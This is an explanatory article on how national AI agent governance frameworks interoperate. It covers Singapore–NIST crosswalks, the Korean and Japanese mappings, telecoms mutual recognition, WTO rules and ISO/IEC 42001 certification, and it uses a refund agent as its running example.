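# Interoperability and mutual recognition among national AI agent governance frameworks

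## What crosswalks, common standards and mutual recognition are

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal that a user sets. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a customer service agent on a language model it licenses from a US developer. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the account, decides whether the complaint is justified and, if so, refunds the customer. The company now wants to sell this refund agent to retailers abroad. Governments are writing separate guidance, standards and laws for agents, and several of them call their frameworks interoperable. That should mean a company can reuse its work under one framework for another, but how much it can reuse depends on what the second country accepts from the first.

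There is no consensus on what counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to do them. Tools and permissions determine the action-space, while instructions and the level of human involvement determine the autonomy. For example, two retailers might buy the same refund agent. One might let it only read accounts and draft refunds for a clerk to approve, while the other lets it pay out anything under $200 on its own. A regulator would be unlikely to regard the two deployments as equivalent.

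Anyone who connects such an agent to a payment system will want evidence that it pays only the refunds that are due and keeps each customer's data from other customers. Assurance is the general term for evidence, from tests, audits or documents, that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment is the formal procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets a rule or standard. The Singapore company can carry it out itself, a retailer can do it before buying, or an outside body can do it for a fee. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, the British standards body's introduction to the field's international vocabulary, calls these first-, second- and third-party assessments, respectively.

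Certification is the outside body's written statement that the agent, or the company's way of running it, meets a standard. Accreditation is official confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent to do its work. The definition in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation in "specific conformity assessment activities". Because accreditation is limited to specific activities, a laboratory accredited to measure radio emissions would need separate accreditation to test refund agents.

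### Five degrees of connection

Two countries can connect their frameworks in at least five ways, and the word "interoperable" covers all of them.

| Connection | What the two countries have | What the second country accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | A table that pairs items of one framework with related items of the other | That the requirements are related; the company still has to show that it meets each one |
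| Common standard | One text that both use | The wording of the requirement, though not necessarily foreign evidence of meeting it |
| Common test method | One procedure for measuring | The way of measuring; it may still insist on its own laboratory and its own pass mark |
| Accepted results or certificates | An agreement on whose reports count | A foreign body's test report or certificate, usually against the second country's own rules |
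| Accepted equivalence | A finding that different rules achieve the same aim | Compliance with the first country's rules in place of its own |

A single requirement illustrates how the arrangements in the table differ. Singapore's guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. Suppose a second country has a rule requiring effective human oversight, and a company's agent pays refunds in both countries. A crosswalk matches the two provisions, which saves the company's compliance officer a few hours but leaves open whether having a clerk approve refunds above $200 satisfies both. A common standard gives the officer one text to work from. With a common test method, laboratories in both countries give the agent the same few hundred invented complaints and count how often it pays without approval. Once the second country accepts foreign test results, its regulator can use the Singapore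 laboratory's report, and nobody repeats the tests. Under equivalence, that regulator no longer applies its own oversight rule to the agent, because it has decided that Singapore's guidance is sufficient.

Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each country accepts the other's test results, certificates or assessment bodies, so it belongs in the fourth row. People often use the phrase to mean what the fifth row describes.

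The rows are ordered only for comparison, and a pair of countries can have one degree without those above it in the table. For example, two governments can run the same test on an agent without sharing a standard for what counts as a good result. The best-established agreements on telecoms equipment have the fourth degree without a common standard.

### Mutual recognition for telecoms equipment

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998) is a convenient example because Singapore and the United States both take part. It took effect in July 1999. The text alone creates no legal obligations, so economies that want binding ones exchange letters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US side of the arrangement. Its *Mutual Recognition Agreements for Conformity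 Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* lists nine partners with which the US has exchanged letters, including Singapore.

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a wireless router in Singapore. Each economy publishes a list of the technical regulations for which it will accept foreign test reports, and the router must meet those on Singapore's list, whatever American rules it also meets. A US laboratory that wants to do the testing gets accredited for those regulations, then applies to NIST, the US "designating authority", which vouches for American laboratories to foreign governments. Under NIST's *Designation Requirements for Singapore*, NIST checks that the application is complete and forwards it to IMDA, the same agency that wrote the agent framework. IMDA has up to 60 days to respond. If it refuses, it must give the laboratory a written explanation, and the laboratory has at least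 another 60 days to answer the objection or fix the problem. Normally, the importing economy will recognise a laboratory whose designation followed the agreed procedure.

After that, IMDA accepts the laboratory's test reports on terms no less favourable than those it gives to Singaporean laboratories, and it normally decides on the router within 45 days of receiving the papers. This is Phase I of the arrangement. Phase II extends recognition to certification bodies, so an American certifier can approve the router for Singapore, where it needs no second certificate. Fewer countries have agreed to Phase II with each other. IMDA's *Mutual Recognition Arrangements (MRA)* lists eight partners for test reports but only the United States, Canada and India for certificates. Under a US regulation that FindLaw reproduces, a foreign body may approve equipment to American requirements only if its home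 economy lets American bodies approve equipment to its own.

An importing economy that doubts a particular laboratory's competence can contest it in exceptional cases, giving written reasons. After a joint check, it can withdraw recognition on 60 days' notice, though it normally still accepts reports that the laboratory issued before the withdrawal. An economy can also suspend its obligations towards a whole partner on 60 days' written notice, and APEC gives loss of confidence in the partner's assessors as one example of a sufficient reason. These procedures don't delay action against a dangerous product. If IMDA finds that the router may break its rules, it can pull it from the market and tell the other government within 15 days.

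So Singapore accepts only that an American laboratory is able to measure a router against Singaporean rules. The arrangement expressly disclaims any recognition that the parties' standards or regulations are equivalent, and according to NIST, the importing party's requirements "always apply". Even this narrow acceptance seems to be worth a lot of money. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report on AI by the World Trade Organization's secretariat, cites a 2023 study by Cernat in which mutual recognition agreements tended to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 percent, and the probability that a firm would take new products to new markets by up to 50 percent.

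### The WTO rules and online services

No government has to sign such an agreement, but WTO members have some general duties under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which treats rules and evidence separately. Members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting another member's different technical regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. This requires them only to consider accepting the regulations. The duty on evidence is firmer. Members shall ensure, "whenever possible", that they accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures, even where the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance.

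In both cases the importing country decides. It may first want consultations on whether the foreign assessors are competent and will remain so, with accreditation as one indication, and it may accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition when another member asks. A country that rejected a Singapore laboratory's report on the refund agent would therefore have several grounds for defending the decision, even if nobody disputed that the agreement applied.

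It is unclear whether the agreement applies to the refund agent. The agreement covers products, and its definitions exclude services, while the agent runs on servers that a retailer abroad reaches over the internet. WTO members have discussed since 1998 whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. The WTO secretariat's report describes the question as still open and adds that members have not taken it up for AI in particular. The same report treats the development and implementation of AI as "at its core, a computer service". The case for counting an agent as a good would be stronger if it were inside a physical product, such as a shop robot.

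If the refund agent is a service, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Marta Soprana, in a thesis on AI policy and trade law, concludes that an AI-specific policy falls under the GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services. Of 141 schedules of commitments under the GATS, 84 contain commitments on computer services, which can give a foreign supplier such as the Singapore company some guarantee of market access. But the GATS has only limited provisions on standards and lacks the detailed rules on regulations and conformity assessment that apply to goods, so it does little to help the company get another country to accept a test report.

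The committee that oversees the goods agreement has discussed AI anyway. The WTO's *WSIS Follow up Reporting 2025*, a submission to a UN commission, describes AI as a particularly prominent item on the committee's agenda and mentions a session on international standards for AI and other emerging technologies. Members raised concerns about mobile applications and cybersecurity in the separate council for services. No member had brought a dispute over an AI measure when the secretariat wrote *Trading with Intelligence*, so no panel had ruled on which AI measures the goods agreement covers.

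### What recognition needs, and how agents strain it

The router example shows what one country needs before it can rely on another's evidence. The requirements and the product must both stay the same long enough for testing, a second laboratory repeating the test must get much the same result, and the importing country must trust whoever did the testing. APEC states only this last condition explicitly, calling it an "essential precondition", and counts properly calibrated instruments as part of it. Stable requirements and repeatable tests are built into the procedures, which include public lists of regulations, with amendments normally published within 60 days, and certification generally based on testing one unmodified sample of each type of equipment.

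Testing one sample is enough for a router because every unit off the line is, for regulatory purposes, the same. When a manufacturer alters a product, the WTO agreement on technical barriers limits the new assessment to what is necessary to establish that the product still complies. A new antenna requires new radio tests, but the electrical safety report may well remain valid. It is much harder to decide what to retest for the refund agent. The US developer may update the underlying model while the Singapore company changes nothing, and nobody can tell from a version number whether the agent has become more generous with refunds, so it could turn out to be necessary to repeat the entire test. In the 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added advice on managing changes because small changes to an agentic system can have outsized effects.

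The requirements also change. IMDA calls its framework a "living document" that will need continuous updating, and the current version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Continuous updating is sensible for guidance in a young field, but it complicates recognition because a foreign regulator would have to know which version a report refers to and whether the differences between versions matter.

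Even repeatable test results may not apply to a different deployment, because the agent's permissions and the software around it can differ. A retailer that lets the agent only draft refunds and one that lets it pay them automatically have given it different permissions, so a report on one setup is weak evidence about the other. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A laboratory testing either agent alone could easily miss this conflict. A useful report would have to record the tools, permissions and connected systems, and the second country would have to decide how far a buyer may depart from them before the report is no longer valid.

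Results also vary from run to run, even when the settings stay the same. Suppose that the agent wrongly pays a refund in 1 case in 100, independently of other cases, and that two equally careful laboratories each test it on 100 complaints. The chance that a laboratory sees no wrongful refunds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The chance that it sees two or more is about 26 percent. One laboratory could easily report a clean record and the other a fault, even though neither made a mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100, a laboratory would need about 300 runs without a failure. A common test method for agents therefore has to fix the number of runs and the pass mark as well as the questions, or differences between the two countries' results may only reflect chance.

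The remaining issue is trust in the assessors. Accreditation judges a laboratory against an established method, but none yet exists for evaluating agents, which IMDA expects will require new testing approaches. Accreditation bodies have an international arrangement for accepting each other's work, and the EU sets conditions for assessment bodies outside its borders, but neither provides such a method. Assessors may also have little access to the model. The Singapore company can show them its instructions, tools and logs, but the model belongs to an American firm that may show very little.

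A government may refuse to accept a foreign laboratory's tests even if the laboratory is competent. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reports that the regulator had stopped recognising 21 laboratories within several months as it tightened its programme on national security grounds. The FCC also set up a faster review for devices with new technologies if they were tested in the US or in an economy with a reciprocal agreement. In 2024, laboratories in those places tested only about 16 percent of the devices that received FCC identifiers, so the US had been relying mostly on laboratories in economies that had no such agreement with it. One of the regulator's worries was that laboratories see confidential information about new products before anyone else does. An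 assessor of the refund agent might need to see the company's instructions to the agent, its security controls and perhaps some real customer records. A government could object to a foreign laboratory holding that information, however well the laboratory runs the tests.

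## Singapore's crosswalks to the US NIST framework

Singapore and the United States have published two crosswalks between their AI frameworks, one in October 2023 and one in May 2025. Singapore's government announced the first by saying that the two countries had made their frameworks interoperable. For the company selling the refund agent, useful interoperability would mean being able to use the records it keeps under Singapore's framework to show a US retailer that it has already done most of the work needed under the American one. The crosswalks help the company find the American equivalents of those records, but they are much less help in showing the retailer that most of the work is done.

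### The NIST AI RMF and AI Verify

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, the Singapore company would write its policies and decide who is responsible for the refund agent. Under Map, it would work out who will use the agent and what could go wrong, such as the agent denying refunds to customers with genuine complaints. Under Measure, it would test the agent and track how often it pays refunds it shouldn't. Under Manage, it would decide which problems to fix first and how to respond to incidents.

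The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory briefly describes something that a well-run organisation has in place. Govern 6.2, for example, covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. The Singapore company licenses its model from a US developer, so it would need a plan in case the model stops working or starts approving every complaint.

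AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission announced in May 2022. It has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth together with social and environmental well-being. A company can assess itself or bring in an outside tester. The assessment includes process checks, in which the company records what it has done under each principle, and technical tests that the toolkit runs on the model, for instance to compare error rates between groups of people.

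The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* that AI Verify sets no thresholds and gives no pass or fail. Even in Singapore, then, a retailer learns from an AI Verify report only what the company found, and has to decide whether that is good enough. This limits what any foreign government could accept from such a report.

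### The October 2023 crosswalk

NIST was running public working groups on its framework when AI Verify came out, and it began working with IMDA from that point. They published the crosswalk on 13 October 2023, alongside the first US-Singapore dialogue on critical and emerging technologies in Washington. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), the announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, promised companies lower compliance costs and greater clarity about meeting both frameworks' requirements. IMDA called the crosswalk a step towards harmonising international frameworks "to reduce industry's cost to meet multiple requirements". Neither announcement estimates the saving. Both governments welcomed the crosswalk as a step towards aligning frameworks, but NIST's page listing it mentions only helping organisations to use the AI RMF, not costs.

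NIST's (2023) table has one row for each of the 19 categories, so its links are very broad. Govern 4, on a culture of considering and communicating AI risk, is linked to every fairness item from 7.1 to 7.9 and every safety item from 4.1 to 4.6, as well as several on transparency and one on accountability. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that when the crosswalk names a whole section like this, all the processes in the section are relevant to the NIST outcome. A compliance officer could reasonably conclude that Govern 4 relates to about a third of AI Verify, which is probably true but too broad to save much time.

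The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, which measure how a system behaves. It connects only the process checks, because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to pair the tests with. The tests can still help a company that follows the AI RMF. Under Measure 2.11, for example, the company evaluates fairness and bias, and NIST suggests several statistical metrics that AI Verify's software can calculate. But at the time of the crosswalk, AI Verify's toolkit supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort cases or predict numbers. It could not have tested the language model inside the refund agent.

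### The May 2025 crosswalk

In 2024, NIST published a Generative AI Profile, which adds suggested actions to the AI RMF for risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. IMDA then supplied a crosswalk from the profile to a newer version of AI Verify that also covers generative AI. This crosswalk, in NIST (2025), is far more detailed than the first. It has a row for each action, identified by a code such as GV-6.2-001, which is the first action under Govern 6.2.

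The table lists 212 actions under 49 of the 72 subcategories. The actions in each subcategory are numbered from 001 without a gap, so IMDA doesn't seem to have skipped any. The other 23 subcategories are absent, presumably because the profile suggests no actions under them. They include two that matter a great deal for an agent that pays out money: Map 3.5, on processes for human oversight, and Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system's behaviour once it is in use.

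On the Singapore side, the 212 actions lead to only 58 different AI Verify items. A few rows show how the pairing works.

| NIST subcategory | Actions in the profile | AI Verify items |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2: roles and responsibilities for human oversight | GV-3.2-001 to 005 | Accountability 9.1.1 for the first four, Security 5.2.1 for the last |
| Govern 6.2: contingency plans for third-party failures | GV-6.2-001 to 007 | Safety 4.5.2 for all seven; five also have one or two security items |
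| Measure 3.3: ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes | MS-3.3-002 and 005 | Accountability 9.10.1 for both |
| Measure 4.2: expert input on whether the system performs as intended | MS-4.2-004 | Human agency and oversight 10.3.2 |

Suppose the Singapore company has completed Safety 4.5.2 and wants to tell an American retailer which NIST actions this covers. Reading the table backwards, it finds eight: the seven under Govern 6.2 and one under Manage 1.3, which is about responding to high-priority risks. It can't tell whether it has done one, a few or all eight, because when several actions are paired with the same item, the pairing can't be reversed to identify a particular action. For example, GV-6.2-005 and GV-6.2-006 are both paired only with Safety 4.5.2, so the company can't use the table to distinguish them.

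The problem is worst for Accountability 9.10.1, which appears in 19 rows, more than any other item. Those rows come from 13 subcategories, including Measure 1.3, on involving independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system; Map 3.4, on whether the people operating the system are proficient; and Measure 3.3, on whether customers can appeal. An American retailer that wanted to know how customers contest a refused refund and received a completed record for 9.10.1 would have to read the record to find out whether it covered appeals.

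The crosswalk is also unreliable in the forward direction. Four of the five actions on roles in human oversight map to Accountability 9.1.1. The Future of Privacy Forum describes AI Verify's accountability principle as ensuring proper management oversight during system development, and the separate principle of human agency and oversight as keeping people able to make decisions. The two requirements are related, but meeting one doesn't satisfy the other. A company could have a manager sign off on every stage of the refund agent's development and still give the retailer's clerk no way to stop a payment.

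A link in the table could mean that two requirements are the same, that one contains the other, or that they partly overlap, and the table doesn't show which. A company can meet both requirements by meeting either one only if they are the same. If the NIST action contains the AI Verify item, a company that has met the AI Verify item still has more to do for the American buyer. If the two overlap, meeting either one leaves part of the other undone, and someone has to read both texts to find out which part.

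Human agency and oversight appears in one of the newer crosswalk's 212 rows, compared with 13 of 19 in the 2023 crosswalk. Reproducibility has gone from 11 rows to none, even though a foreign laboratory would care about it more than almost anything else. Some of this is due to the format, since a broad row will match nearly every principle, and the newer crosswalk also starts from a different NIST document. Still, the newer, more precise crosswalk gives little support for reading the 2023 one as evidence that the two countries' frameworks agree closely on human oversight.

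NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the page that lists both tables, states that a listing implies neither that NIST endorses the other framework nor that "either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". NIST staff check that a submission reflects the AI RMF accurately, but the published rules don't require them to check its account of the other framework. NIST therefore agrees only to list the tables, not to accept an AI Verify report in place of anything. The AI RMF is voluntary, so it has no approval that such a report could replace.

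### How Korea and Japan map their frameworks

Korea has published a crosswalk that deals with some of these weaknesses. Its Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) has a guidebook on developing trustworthy AI that lists 67 items, each phrased as a question to the developer. The crosswalk in NIST (2024) has two tables, one mapping the Korean items to NIST's subcategories and the other mapping the subcategories to the items, and it marks the gaps.

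Four of the Korean items have no NIST equivalent. One is about whether the developer has examined bias that comes from the user interface, and another is about whether it removed too many features while preparing the data. The gaps are larger in the other direction, where 19 of NIST's 72 subcategories match none of the 67 Korean items. These include setting a risk tolerance, keeping an inventory of AI systems, retiring systems safely, monitoring pre-trained models and planning for monitoring after deployment. A Korean developer of a refund agent can therefore see roughly what an American buyer might ask for that isn't in the guidebook. A Singaporean developer can't find such gaps in the 2025 table, because every row has an entry.

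Korea also marks four links with an asterisk to show that they hold in one direction only. In these cases the Korean item is a subset of a broader NIST subcategory. For example, a question about internal guidelines on AI governance links to Govern 6.1, on third-party risks, but the second table has no link from Govern 6.1 back to the guidelines. Safety 4.5.2 illustrates the same problem of reversal, but here the asterisk alerts the reader to it.

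Even so, some of the unmarked links are loose. TTA's last item is about whether the developer has explained to users that they are interacting with an AI. Both tables pair it with Map 3.4, which is about whether operators and practitioners are proficient with the system. These are different requirements, since a company could tell customers that its refund agent is an AI without training its clerks to supervise it.

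Japan took another approach. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, published in September 2024 after an April crosswalk on terminology, compares the AI RMF with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business topic by topic. It has a column for notable similarities and differences, and six of the 39 topics have text describing how the two documents differ. On decommissioning, NIST emphasises mechanisms and clear responsibilities for taking a system out of use safely, while Japan's guidelines focus on what to disclose to stakeholders afterwards. A company that withdrew the refund agent could do one of these well and forget the other. On pre-trained models, NIST lists several reasons to monitor them, including privacy, bias and unexpected effects, while Japan's guidelines cover security in more detail, such as detecting and removing poisoned training data.

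The remaining 33 topics are marked "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means no major conceptual differences and "does not imply that no differences are present". Human oversight is one of these topics, so a company can't learn from the column what either country would expect of the clerk who approves refunds.

I expect companies to find Korea's format the most useful of the three, because a compliance officer can act on a list of gaps. Japan's column, where it is filled in, better explains why two frameworks differ. None of these crosswalks commits a government to accepting evidence from another country.

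### Can crosswalks be chained?

A company that faces five or six frameworks would like to avoid a separate crosswalk for every pair. Six frameworks make 15 pairs, but five crosswalks would be enough if one framework served as a hub, each of the others had a crosswalk to it, and links could be followed from one table to the next. The published tables can be used to test whether links can be followed this way, because they provide two routes from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

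ISO/IEC 42001 can be mapped to the NIST framework directly or through AI Verify. For the indirect route, the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) pairs groups of controls in the standard with AI Verify items. The direct route is a table that Microsoft provided and NIST lists, based on the final draft of the standard. If crosswalks can be chained, both routes should give about the same mappings.

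Govern 6.2, discussed earlier, is about having a contingency plan in case the US developer's model fails. The 2023 crosswalk maps only whole categories, so a comparison has to start from Govern 6, which covers third-party and supply chain risks.

| AI Verify items linked to Govern 6 | ISO/IEC 42001 controls linked to those items |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.2 | A.8, information for interested parties |
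| Reproducibility 3.13, Safety 4.4 and 4.5, Data Governance 8.4, Accountability 9.5 | A.6, AI system life cycle |
| Data Governance 8.1 to 8.3 | A.7, data for AI systems |

The direct table maps both Govern 6.1 and Govern 6.2 to B.10.2 (allocating responsibilities) and B.10.3 (suppliers). Annex B of the standard gives guidance on the controls in Annex A under matching numbers, so these correspond to A.10, which covers third-party and customer relationships. The chain leads the company to three other groups of controls and misses A.10, the obvious place to look for controls on suppliers.

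The more detailed 2025 crosswalk agrees slightly better with the direct table. Four of the ten actions under Govern 6.1 map to Accountability 9.7.1, which maps to A.10, as in the direct table. But all seven actions under Govern 6.2 still lead to A.6. The 19 actions that map to Accountability 9.10.1 can't be traced further through that item because the ISO crosswalk has no row for it, and 18 of them have no other link.

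Part of the trouble is that AI Verify changed between the tables. The safety items stop at 4.6 in the 2024 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 but run to 4.10 in the 2025 crosswalk. Of the 58 AI Verify items in the 2025 table, 22 have no row in the ISO crosswalk. Where a number appears in both, it may no longer refer to the same check. Updating all the tables together each time one of the frameworks changes would fix this, but it would take considerable work, and nobody is required to maintain them.

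Updating wouldn't fix the other part of the problem, which is that "related to" doesn't carry over from one link to the next. A contingency plan for the model's failure is related to safety checks, because an outage can cause harm. Safety checks are related to the system's life cycle, because a company carries them out during development and operation. Each link is reasonable, but the end result is wrong, because an auditor who asks how the company divides responsibilities with its supplier wants to see a contract, not a description of the development process. Equality would carry over, and so would containment if every link ran in the same direction, but overlap doesn't, and the tables along this route don't specify which links are of which kind.

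The direct table is not necessarily correct, however. It is one company's reading of a draft, and it contains small mistakes, such as labelling B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. The chain's result is also partly reasonable, because life-cycle controls have some bearing on a supplier's failure. This test covers only one item, but a fairly easy one, since a section of the ISO standard is devoted to its subject. I expect chains to do worse on topics that the frameworks divide up differently, such as human oversight.

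### Singapore's agentic framework and its missing crosswalk

Neither of Singapore's crosswalks to NIST is about agents. Its guidance on agents is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its digital minister launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The agentic framework builds on a general one from 2020 and is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026.

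The framework has four dimensions, and the first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment. The company considers how much damage an error could do, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and whether its actions can be undone. IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by these criteria. Its agent handles about 60 percent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes. This dimension also covers limits on the agent's tools and how to give each agent its own identity.

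The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. The company divides responsibilities among its own teams and with outside suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval. IMDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. For example, a clerk who has approved 400 refunds in a row, at three seconds each, is probably not reading them. Version 1.5 therefore suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take.

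The third covers technical controls and processes. IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces to instructions that the model is supposed to follow. For the refund agent, this means blocking the payment tool above $200, not just telling the model to ask a clerk first. Before release, the company should test whole workflows as well as final answers, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, and repeat the tests because results vary. IMDA was already developing separate guidelines for testing agents when the framework came out. The company should release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

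The fourth dimension is end-user responsibility. Customers should know they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so they don't forget how to do the job themselves. For example, somebody at the retailer still needs to know how to process a refund if the agent is down for a week.

This framework has no crosswalk to the AI RMF, although some coverage says it does. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, calls the crosswalk the framework's most practical feature for global enterprises and advises them to reuse their compliance work across American, European and Asian markets. The full texts of IMDA's versions 1.0 and 1.5 contain no crosswalk and do not mention NIST. The annexes to version 1.5 are a reading list and a call for feedback and case studies, and its list of changes covers new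 risks, controls and examples. An IMDA update of 5 June 2026 lists one more case study, from MSD, but no crosswalk.

NIST's list of crosswalks had no entries about agents either when it was archived in June 2026. The newest were two August 2025 crosswalks to ISO standards.

The mistake seems to come from the 2023 and 2025 documents. AlgeriaTech cites an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, which said that IMDA had mapped Singapore's "AI governance frameworks" to standards including NIST's. That is true of AI Verify, but AlgeriaTech's article applies it to the agentic framework. The article also estimates that a company following the framework and its supposed NIST mapping is already 70 to 80 percent aligned with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

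As of June 2026, the only crosswalks for agents are private work. For example, *World's First Agentic AI Governance Framework* (Hamamoto, 2026), published on a Japanese company's website, breaks down Singapore's framework and includes a crosswalk to ISO, NIST and the EU AI Act. Companies may find such crosswalks helpful as a starting point, but no government has agreed to them.

The Singapore company could also draw up its own table, which wouldn't be hard for parts of the framework. IMDA's advice on outside suppliers fits Govern 6 reasonably well, its approval checkpoints are close to Map 3.5, and its advice on monitoring resembles Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1. The parts specific to agents would be harder. None of NIST's 72 subcategories is about which tools a system may call, how much money it may spend without approval, or what happens when one agent passes a task to another. The company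 would have to pair IMDA's detailed advice on these points with very general statements about managing risk, and persuade each American customer that the pairing makes sense.

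## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and who accepts them

ISO/IEC 42001 gives every country the same text, so the Singapore company doesn't have to compare two, as it does with a crosswalk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 as the first international management system standard for AI. An outside body can certify a company against it, so the company behind the refund agent could show a retailer in Sydney or Osaka a certificate instead of a crosswalk. But the certificate would cover how the company manages its AI, and the retailer mostly wants to know how the agent behaves.

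### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a particular product performs. It has the same structure as ISO's other management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Standards Australia's short guide *Spotlight on* lists the standard's subjects as policy, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. At the Singapore company, management would adopt a policy on AI and put someone in charge of it. Staff would list what could go wrong, such as the agent paying fraudulent claims or turning down honest ones, decide how to treat each risk, and assess how the agent might affect customers. They would then keep records, check whether their measures work, and fix any that don't.

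Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are specific measures for managing AI risks. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* counts 38 of them under nine objectives, which range from setting an AI policy and assigning responsibilities to managing data and dealing with suppliers. A company doesn't have to use them all. It can also design its own controls, according to the annex text reproduced in *List of documents required for ISO 42001 documentation* (2024) by the certifier SIS Certifications.

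The company records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies the ones it leaves out. The Singapore company might leave out a control on preparing training data because it licenses its model and trains none itself. Leaving out the controls on suppliers would be much harder to justify. Two companies with nearly identical agents can therefore be certified to the same standard while applying quite different controls.

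The company also has to define the scope of its management system: the activities, sites and AI systems it covers. If a retailer is buying a refund agent, a scope of "Development and operation of the refund agent, Singapore office" would cover it. But a company whose scope is "Use of AI in recruitment" could hold a genuine certificate that has nothing to do with refunds.

### From application to surveillance visits

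Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since July 2025 they have also had ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems. ISO says the newer standard is meant to make these audits consistent and credible. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a checklist that reproduces most of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), so we can follow the Singapore company through an audit in some detail.

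In its application, the company gives the scope it wants, its sites, any outsourced processes and any consultants who helped it prepare. The certifier accepts or declines after checking whether it has suitable auditors, who in this case must know both language models and retail. It can't certify a company it has advised on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Before the audit, the company must tell the certifier about any relevant information it can't show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit properly without this information, the audit has to wait. The company's risk assessment must cover its dependence on the US developer's model, even though the company doesn't control the model.

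The audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and report in writing on whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what its documents describe. Suppose its procedures require a clerk to approve refunds above $200 and an engineer to rerun a set of test complaints after every model update. An auditor might ask for the approval log for one week in May and the test records for the last two updates. If the records for one update are missing, the auditor records a nonconformity. Because auditors look only at samples, they must tell the company at the closing meeting that the audit leaves some uncertainty.

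Before granting a certificate, the certifier has to verify that the company has fixed any major nonconformities, but it needs only a credible plan for fixing minor ones. If it can't verify that a major one has been fixed within six months of stage 2 of the audit, it has to repeat that stage. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate can't be the ones who did the audit.

The certificate normally runs for three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the certification decision. In the third year they carry out a full recertification audit. Surveillance audits cover complaints, corrections of earlier problems, changes to the management system, and whether the company is meeting its own objectives. Between visits, the company must tell the certifier about major changes to its management system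 and processes. The certifier can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint.

ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reproduces it, requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The company can tell retailers that its management system is certified, but it can't put the certifier's mark on the refund agent or imply that the agent itself is certified. According to a note in the general standard, this kind of audit "is not a legal compliance audit", so a foreign regulator shouldn't read the certificate as a finding that the company obeys even Singapore's laws.

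### How a certificate crosses a border

A retailer in Sydney has probably never heard of the Singapore company's certifier. It has reason to trust the certificate because other organisations have checked the certifier, and others have checked those organisations.

| Link in the chain | For the refund agent | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The Singapore company | That it manages its AI as the standard requires |
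| Certification body | The certifier the company hires | That the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| National accreditation body | The Singapore Accreditation Council, if it accredited the certifier | That the certifier is competent to audit AI management systems |
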